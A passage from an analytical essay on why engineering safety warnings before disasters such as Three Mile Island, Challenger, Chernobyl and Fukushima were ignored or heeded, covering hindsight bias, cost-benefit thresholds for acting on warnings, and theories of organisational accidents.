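Nobody at the company refuted Dunn, but staff who dealt with customers worried that following his advice might fill the pressuriser completely, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure. In August 1978 they asked another department to settle the question, which was still unresolved when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island nearly eight months later.

At least two people outside the company had seen the same danger. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had analysed the misleading water level more than a year before the accident. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and its advisory committee all received his analysis, but again nobody passed it on to the plants.

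At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Dunn's advice was about this decision. Sending it out would have taken a letter to a handful of electricity companies. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or significantly more if the owners could not repair the reactor, and they never did.

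It is less certain that the letter would have worked. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The plant's procedure for a valve stuck open did not explain that coolant would be leaking. One of the operators had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company had changed nothing. The Kemeny Commission found that both the plant's owners and the manufacturer had, in important cases, failed to gather, analyse or act on safety information.

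The plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox, which replied that the operators had ignored procedures they already had. The companies settled in 1983, during the trial, so no court decided how to divide the blame. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* records a separate investigation in late 1979 into whether the manufacturer had broken federal rules on reporting safety defects.

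The Kemeny Commission also criticised the NRC for not using the Reactor Safety Study systematically. It said the study's figures meant that such an accident "should have been expected" within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That claim is roughly fair for the leak but not for the core damage, which the study had rated much less likely. Dunn's memo was more useful than the study's frequency estimates because it explained how operators could turn a leak into a damaged core.

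### Eight years of warnings about a joint

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings, one meant as a backup, kept the hot gas in. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the loss of Challenger to the failure of the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

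Engineers had known since 1977 that the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets did not work as designed. That year Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, filled a case with water under pressure and found that the joint bent open when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted memos for his branch chief to sign in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to the second. In February 1979 Ray visited a manufacturer of O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joint. Its staff told him that the gap the rings had to seal was larger than any in their experience.

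Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. NASA and Thiokol responded by working out how much erosion they could accept. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. That left a margin of about 5 per cent, though later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

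In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and the gas had reached the backup ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every flight, issuing six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it should have been suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy replied that the nozzle ring had been faulty from the start and that an inadequate leak test had missed it.

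Thiokol's engineers were also becoming alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned Robert Lund, his vice president for engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the joint was as likely to fail as to hold, and that failure would mean loss of life. He asked for a team to work solely on the problem. Thiokol set one up in August, but it depended on eight to ten engineers, and his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on its progress in October.

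NASA's headquarters knew about the erosion. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail, calling the problem critical but saying that it was safe to keep flying. In December, with the joint still not fixed, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system. The engineer who had first proposed this told Rogers that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said that marking it closed was an error.

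### The night before the launch

Cold was a newer concern. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the coldest yet, and Boisjoly found grease "black just like coal" where gas had blown past two of the seals. Thiokol told Marshall the next month that low temperatures made such leaks more likely, but called the condition acceptable. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning's launch would be far colder. The Rogers Commission later put the temperature of Challenger's joints at 31 degrees.

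At about 8:45 that evening, the engineers presented their charts by telephone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53 degrees or warmer. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

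Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers again. Thiokol came back on the line, said the evidence was inconclusive, and recommended launching.

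Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that Marshall had never challenged a recommendation against flying this way before. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and he did not notice the reversal until days later. The evidence was inconclusive, so the normal rule would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

The reversed rule also required an impossible proof. Feynman observed at the hearing that five of the joints had not failed in the cold, so if Boisjoly had claimed to prove that all of them would fail, he would have been wrong. An engineer who thinks a disaster has a one in ten chance of happening can't prove that it will happen.

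The warning did not go much further. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered already resolved and a matter for his own level of management. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. John Young, head of the astronaut office, said nobody he knew of had heard about the seal problem.

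Acting that night would have required only a short delay. In its first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later in the day to launch Challenger. Redesigning the joint would have taken much longer, since Thompson had estimated that some of the lasting solutions would take several years.

### Did the engineers' data support them?

When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that a colder launch was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees, which seemed to show that temperature made no difference.

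The people on the call had compared only the flights with damage, and the Rogers Commission added the flights without it. All four launches at 63 degrees or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66 degrees or above. Those 20 include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would be about one in 300.

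This evidence is weaker than it looks because the count covers only field joints. The commission's table also lists damage to nozzle joints, and including it raises the number of warm flights with damage to ten. Chance alone would then produce the pattern about one time in 11. There is a good reason to leave the nozzle joints out, since a field joint failed on Challenger, but the engineers could not have known which kind of joint would fail.

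The four cold flights also all came after NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the field joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, so hot gas could reach them more easily. Comparing only the 15 flights after this change removes that difference. All four cold flights had damage to a field joint, compared with two of the 11 warm ones, which would happen by chance about one time in 90. This is still good evidence that cold mattered, though choosing the dividing temperature after looking at the data makes the pattern seem slightly stronger than it is.

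The other tests gave conflicting evidence. In Thiokol's laboratory, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal at 100 degrees as the gap widened, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50. The joint had to seal in well under a second, so even the 75-degree result was too slow, yet shuttles had flown safely at that temperature. Three full-size motors had fired without damage at 40 to 49 degrees, although workers had tried to smooth the holes out of the putty before such tests. Mulloy also cited two tests in which a ring sealed at 30 degrees, but they used a test rig instead of a real joint.

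In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued that the engineers' charts hid a clear link between cold and damage. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had confused air temperature with O-ring temperature and assumed the engineers had data that they lacked that night. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the earlier flights and estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees to be at least 13 per cent, though this meant extrapolating more than 20 degrees below the coldest flight.

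The engineers' data supported their claim that cold made the seals worse, but did not establish 53 degrees as the point where flying became unsafe. That was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had launched. NASA's managers attacked the 53-degree threshold, and the general claim about cold was dismissed along with it.

People still disagree about how much to blame the managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that managers knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, sets out the sociologist Diane Vaughan's argument that they made a mistake while sincerely following the rules. In her account, a waiver was a formal decision about risk, not a way of ignoring a constraint. She may well be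 right about their motives, but then the rules look worse, because they let one project manager impose a constraint and waive it six times without his superiors knowing.

### The control rods at Ignalina

Soviet engineers discovered a dangerous fault in the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, more than two years before the accident. In late 1983, while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, they found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Control rods absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction, and operators insert them all at once in an emergency.

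The problem was a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part of each control rod. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with more than a metre of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up for a few seconds. The effect was small when many rods were already partly inserted, but when nearly all of them were withdrawn, an emergency shutdown could cause a power surge.

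The fullest international account is *INSAG-7* (1992), by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to INSAG, the chief designer of the RBMK told the other organisations involved, including the plants, that he would correct the fault. He did not change the design, and the plants did not adopt the operating limits he recommended. People in the industry apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

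The dangerous conditions occurred on 26 April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl ran a delayed test at low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The operators had a rule about how many rods to keep in the core, but they thought it was for controlling how power was distributed. Nobody had explained that the emergency shutdown depended on it. Soviet officials had shared little with other plants about a 1975 accident at a Leningrad RBMK reactor, which had revealed related weaknesses. The designer's notice may have reached the plants, but the people in the control room did not know what it meant for them.

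At least part of the remedy was easy. Soon after the accident, Soviet plants stopped withdrawing the rods all the way, which required no new equipment. Redesigned rods came later.

INSAG's first report, in 1986, had mostly blamed the operators. It relied on what Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that August, and described a series of deliberate rule violations. The following year a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy who had supervised the test to ten years each in a labour camp.

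A Soviet commission reopened the Chernobyl case and in 1991 put much more weight on the reactor's design. *INSAG-7* did the same and withdrew several of the charges against the operators. For example, INSAG had said in 1986 that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat. It now accepted that no such rule had existed, so the operators could hardly have broken it deliberately.

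INSAG still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged". It thought that inserting the control rods had probably been decisive, but that nobody knew for certain what started the power surge. Another design flaw, which sped up the reaction as cooling water turned to steam, also contributed. Experts still disagree about how much each mattered, but they agree that the fault found at Ignalina was real.

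The change of blame between the two reports shows that an inquiry can be misled by the people it relies on for information. In 1986 INSAG's experts depended on officials who had an interest in protecting the design, and six years later they had to correct their conclusion.

### The 15.7-metre wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above the sea. By 2009 it assumed that no tsunami would rise above 6.1 metres. Geologists had reason to doubt this, because the Jogan tsunami of 869 had carried sand kilometres inland across the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and researchers had been mapping the deposits since around 1990.

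When TEPCO modelled a repeat of the Jogan tsunami, it got a wave about nine metres high, which would have flooded the seawater pumps on the shore but not the ground around the reactors. At a government review panel meeting in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why the company's safety review had ignored Jogan. TEPCO's representative answered that the historical damage did not seem to have been very great. The regulator did not require new defences.

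In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone off the Pacific coast, and estimated a 20 per cent chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years. There was no record of one off Fukushima. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary modelled the earthquake that caused a great tsunami farther north in 1896 as if it had occurred off Fukushima, and calculated a wave that reached 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. Many accounts mistakenly link this figure to Jogan.

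Staff showed the result that June to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. At the end of July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the 2002 forecast was a sound basis for design, and to leave TEPCO's defences as they were until the study was finished. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the reactor site to a height of about 15 metres.

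That agreement is partly a coincidence, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the model and the water came over the site from a different direction. The calculation was still right that the sea could reach the ground where the plant kept its backup power, which was the most important point.

TEPCO's staff had estimated that a seawall would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars. The tsunami came less than three years after Muto's decision, so the wall might not have been finished in time even if work had started immediately. Making doors and equipment rooms watertight would have been quicker. In 2012 the company acknowledged that it had also been reluctant because its managers feared that admitting a need for stronger protection would bring lawsuits and pressure to close plants.

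In 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the regulator and the company had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut all power to the plant. It argued that the industry had so much influence over its regulators that they helped it avoid or delay new requirements. If this is right, reporting the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate earlier might not have changed much, because the regulator was unlikely to insist on anything TEPCO opposed.

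Japanese courts have since disagreed about what TEPCO's executives should have done. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two others of criminal negligence. The court reasoned that only shutting down the plant would have prevented the accident, and that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to require them to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive in March 2025, after the third had died.

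In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, by three to one, that the state did not owe residents compensation. It reasoned that if the regulator had ordered defences, TEPCO would have built a wall to stop the tsunami in its model, and the real one would probably still have flooded the plant. Less than a month later, in a suit by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court held that making buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster and that there had been time to do it. It ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, finding that the executives had lacked sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

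These rulings apply legal tests of blame, which are stricter than the test a safety engineer should use. A forecast too uncertain to convict anyone for ignoring it can still be a good reason to buy watertight doors. Muto's request for a study was reasonable, but it was a mistake not to take cheaper precautions while waiting for the results.

### Where each warning stopped

| Accident | What engineers had found | Where the warning stopped | Quickest useful response |
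|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Operators could mistake a leak for too much water and turn off the pumps | It never reached the operators at risk, because the manufacturer and regulator did not pass it on | A letter to the plants |
| Challenger | Cold made the O-rings slower to seal | It reached the managers of the booster project, who judged it unproven; senior launch officials did not hear it | Waiting for warmer weather |
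| Chernobyl | Inserting fully withdrawn control rods could raise the power | Designers and officials kept the danger largely to themselves; the operators did not know its significance | A limit on withdrawing the rods |
| Fukushima | A tsunami could rise well above the level of the site | An executive postponed action until outside experts had studied the forecast | Watertight doors and equipment rooms |

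Three Mile Island was the clearest case of failure to act on a warning. Dunn understood how the accident could happen, and his remedy took so little to adopt that it was clearly worthwhile even without knowing how often valves stuck. Chernobyl was also mainly a failure to act. The designers misjudged how likely the dangerous conditions were, but they had already agreed that the control rods needed correcting.

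Fukushima was also a failure to act, though a less clear one because seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast. TEPCO had a calculation showing that a tsunami could flood the site, and cheap protection would have been justified even if the chance of such a wave was quite small.

The most serious failure to estimate risk came before the Challenger accident. NASA and Thiokol relied on a maximum for seal erosion even though the erosion on a 1985 flight had been nearly twice that, and the night before the launch nobody could say how likely the seals were to fail at 31 degrees. But the managers could have delayed the launch by a day without knowing how likely failure was. Ray had also asked for a new joint in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew, for reasons unrelated to the cold.

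## Why some warnings are acted on and others are not

Accident investigators start from a disaster and search backwards for anyone who foresaw it. Their inquiries would therefore give the impression that engineers usually see disasters coming and managers usually ignore them, even if most warnings were wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and the loss of Challenger leave that impression. NASA's list of shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle had hundreds of entries, and the booster joint that failed on Challenger was only one of them.

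Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the hazards behind disasters including Chernobyl, Challenger and Fukushima were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. The inquiry reports largely support this for the accidents they cover. But they can't show that known hazards usually go unaddressed, because they don't cover hazards that were fixed before they could cause a disaster.

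### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Investigators and their readers also know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

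Fischhoff found that people judge an outcome more likely once they are told it happened. Students who did not know who had won a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, and people who had read the outcome rated it more likely every time, by 11 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, but no outcome had an initial estimate below 6 per cent, so we can't infer from the experiment how hindsight affects judgements about something as rare as a core melt.

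Some of this increase could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9 points more likely than students who had not been told it. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and those who knew it themselves guessed about 9 points too high. Anyone who reads an inquiry report and judges what NASA's managers should have seen is making the same kind of guess.

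The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a memo about O-rings may stand out in an archive because the reader knows the shuttle was lost.

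Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in many different settings, so the bias is probably real, even if its size varies. The paper also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

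Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments about a safety decision. They asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could keep an operator at a drawbridge all winter, for $100,000 a year, to prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. They told the students to favour the operator if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. Among students who made the decision in advance, 24 per cent wanted the operator. The others heard the same evidence at a mock trial after a flood, and 57 per cent held that the city should have hired one. The judge also warned half of these jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, which made no difference.

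This shows that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may also underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. Here the evidence seems to favour the students who decided in advance. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, so even if it had flooded in all five, the annual chance of a flood would have been about 8 per cent.

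Inquiry reports may also pass hindsight bias on to their readers. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that written accounts reflect their author's bias and can increase the reader's.

### Warnings that people acted on

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the earthquake of March 2011, and the tsunami there was about 13 metres high. All three reactors at Onagawa shut down safely because Tohoku Electric Power had built them 14.8 metres above the sea. When the company planned the plant in the late 1960s, the expected tsunami was only about three metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on the planning committee, knew of the Jogan tsunami of 869 and insisted on higher ground. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, which put the reactors on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump up seawater.

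Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving less than a metre to spare, and seawater in a basement disabled two of one reactor's three emergency generators. Hirai had better evidence than TEPCO's planners did, because large tsunamis had struck the coast near Onagawa in 1896 and 1933. He also raised the issue before construction, when a higher site was relatively cheap. Tohoku Electric later increased its estimate of the largest tsunami to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6. Both figures were below the level of the reactors, so the company could accept them easily, whereas TEPCO could not accept an estimate of 15.7 metres without admitting that its plant was unsafe.

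A late, inexpensive change helped at Tokai No. 2, a plant farther south. The local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, and the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. The wall was not quite finished, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

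In New York in 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier acted on a warning about his own work. His 59-storey Citicorp tower stood on four columns, with one at the middle of each side instead of at each corner. A student's question led him to recheck the effect of wind blowing diagonally at the corners, and he calculated that it raised the load on some braces by 40 per cent. He had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the building's sway, a storm of a strength expected about once in 16 years could bring the tower down. He told the bank and the city. Welders reinforced the joints at night over the following weeks, but the public did not find out until 1995.

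LeMessurier expected the admission to ruin him, so he had a strong reason to keep quiet. The kind of storm he feared never came, and nobody knows whether the repair saved the tower. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later recalculated the wind loads and concluded that diagonal winds were not the threat he had thought, so this famous example of a heeded warning may have been a false alarm.

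In 1976 the US government acted quickly on a warning about swine flu. Early that year soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that scientists believed no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. David Sencer, who directed the US Center for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating the whole population. He argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme 11 days later.

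More than 40 million Americans had the injection. In December officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 people. The epidemic never came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

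The World Health Organization considered the same outbreak and chose to wait and see. Dehner (*WHO Knows Best?*, 2010) attributes this choice to limits on what the WHO's member states could do, not to a different view of the virus. An organisation that can't respond to a warning has less reason to take it seriously, however strong the evidence is.

| Case | Who decided | Cost of acting | Evidence the decision-makers asked for |
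|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa, 1960s | Planning committee with a senior engineer on it | Modest, before construction | Records of past tsunamis |
| Citicorp, 1978 | The tower's engineer, then the bank | Millions of dollars | One engineer's calculations |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Head of the disease agency, then the president | $137 million | A new strain spreading at one base |
| Challenger, 1986 | Managers of the booster project | A short delay | Proof that the seals would fail |
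| Fukushima, 2008 | A senior nuclear executive | Tens of billions of yen for a seawall | A further study of the earthquake forecast |

The standard of proof people required explains these decisions better than cost does. NASA launched Challenger even though a delay would have been cheap, while Sencer recommended vaccinating a whole country despite the expense. Hirai, LeMessurier and Sencer acted on evidence that left plenty of room for doubt, while the managers at NASA and TEPCO wanted more. But people who are reluctant to act for some other reason often ask for more proof, so a high standard may be a result of their reluctance rather than its cause.

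### When a warning is worth acting on

A simple rule for how much proof to require is that people should act when the probability of the loss multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of acting. The American judge Learned Hand proposed this as a test of negligence in 1947, and Kamin and Rachlinski used it in their bridge experiment.

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, acting is justified whenever the probability of that loss is above 1 per cent. Suppose that one warning in 50 is right. Responding to all 50 costs half as much as the loss from ignoring them, so it makes sense to act on every warning, even though 49 of the responses will look needless. The table applies the same rule to 200 warnings and counts costs in units of one response.

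| Warnings that are right | Needless responses | Cost of acting on all 200 | Loss from ignoring all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 190 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 196 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 in 100 | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 in 200 | 199 | 200 | 100 |

Acting on every warning is an excellent policy in the top row and a wasteful one in the bottom row, but the number of false alarms is nearly the same in both. Someone who judges the policy only by its false alarms therefore can't tell which situation they are in.

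The table also assumes that the response always works. If it prevented only half the loss, the threshold would double to 2 per cent, and acting on warnings that are right one time in 50 would merely break even.

The swine flu decision was defensible by this rule. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost to the United States at $3.9 billion for the 1968 pandemic and $7 billion for the 1957 pandemic. The vaccination programme had a budget of $137 million, so it was worth funding if the chance of a similar pandemic was above roughly 2 to 4 per cent. Spending by the states and the lawsuits that followed raised the cost to about $225 million. At that cost, and with a vaccine that prevented half the loss, the threshold would have been between 6 and 12 per cent.

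In *Swine flu of 1976*, Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the government's study of the episode, says that major flu pandemics occur about three times a century, a chance of about 3 per cent in any given year. The discovery of a new strain already spreading between people must have raised the odds well above that.

The officials' mistake was committing to the whole programme at once. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer thought distribution would then take too long, and he had a point, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks began. But Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never properly discussed the idea in its meeting. The officials also had not agreed on what evidence would make them stop. The programme continued after British researchers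 gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

### What false alarms do to support

Officials who follow the rule will usually look foolish. If one warning in 50 is right, an official who acts on ten of them during a career has an 82 per cent chance of never being proved right. Ignoring all ten would save money and carry the same 82 per cent chance of never being proved wrong.

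Hindsight makes this worse because it also distorts judgements about events that did not happen. In 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people later tried to recall their predictions, they underestimated the probabilities they had given to events that did not happen. So after a false alarm, people who supported the response may sincerely believe they always had doubts.

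The public may also stop responding to warnings after false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. If each needless response makes people less likely to listen next time, the threshold for acting should be higher. This is a good reason to begin with the less burdensome part of a response and to state the odds publicly before the outcome is known.

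Nobody knows what share of safety warnings are right in any industry, so the figure of one in 50 is only an illustration. To find out how often regulators overreact, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. Only four, including swine flu, met their definition of a false alarm. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

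That conclusion goes too far. Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no harm. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although many frightened parents refused it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the same research counted many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Hansen and Tickner also make at least one factual error, writing that Rasmussen's study left out human error. Four is probably the minimum number of false alarms among the 88, and it is weak evidence of how often a warning is right.

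### Explanations for ignored warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner argued that warnings fail because information is scattered. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he analysed 84 British accident reports and described an "incubation period" in which signs of danger build up but no person or group puts them together. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local people had complained about the heaps for years, but the coal board treated them as outsiders who did not understand the matter. Turner's account implies that a warning is most likely to fail when it has to pass between organisations or comes from someone without professional standing.

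Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, put more weight on the technology. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, is about systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators can't easily follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. On this view, warnings fail because hardly anyone can recognise the dangerous combination of faults in advance.

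Diane Vaughan attributed ignored warnings to gradual acceptance, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle came back safely with a damaged O-ring, NASA and its contractor had another reason to regard the damage as normal. Her explanation predicts that organisations will ignore a danger that builds up through many harmless episodes and react more strongly to one that appears suddenly.

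Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that rarely failed, spending time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant. In these "high-reliability organisations" they found leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the power to stop an operation. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor who spots a hazard can halt landings. The theory implies that such organisations will act on warnings that others ignore. But the Berkeley group had the reverse of Turner's problem. It chose its cases for their good records, so it could not tell whether organisations that failed had the same features.

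Other accounts point to incentives. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to someone, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. The agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to precaution partly to businesses that expect short-term losses and partly to scientists who insist on very strong evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and two of the airliners crashed.

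Incentives can also conflict within a single agency. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) recounts how the US Atomic Energy Commission helped test a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954 despite reports of unfavourable winds. The explosion was twice as powerful as scientists had predicted, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. One of the fishermen died that September. The commission had a stake in further tests, and it also told the public that the radioactivity would soon fade.

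### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the reliability school's. He chose the US nuclear arsenal because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to strongly support the reliability school. If Perrow's theory held up even there, that would count heavily in its favour.

Sagan found a long series of near misses in declassified records. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba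 towards Florida, because someone was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

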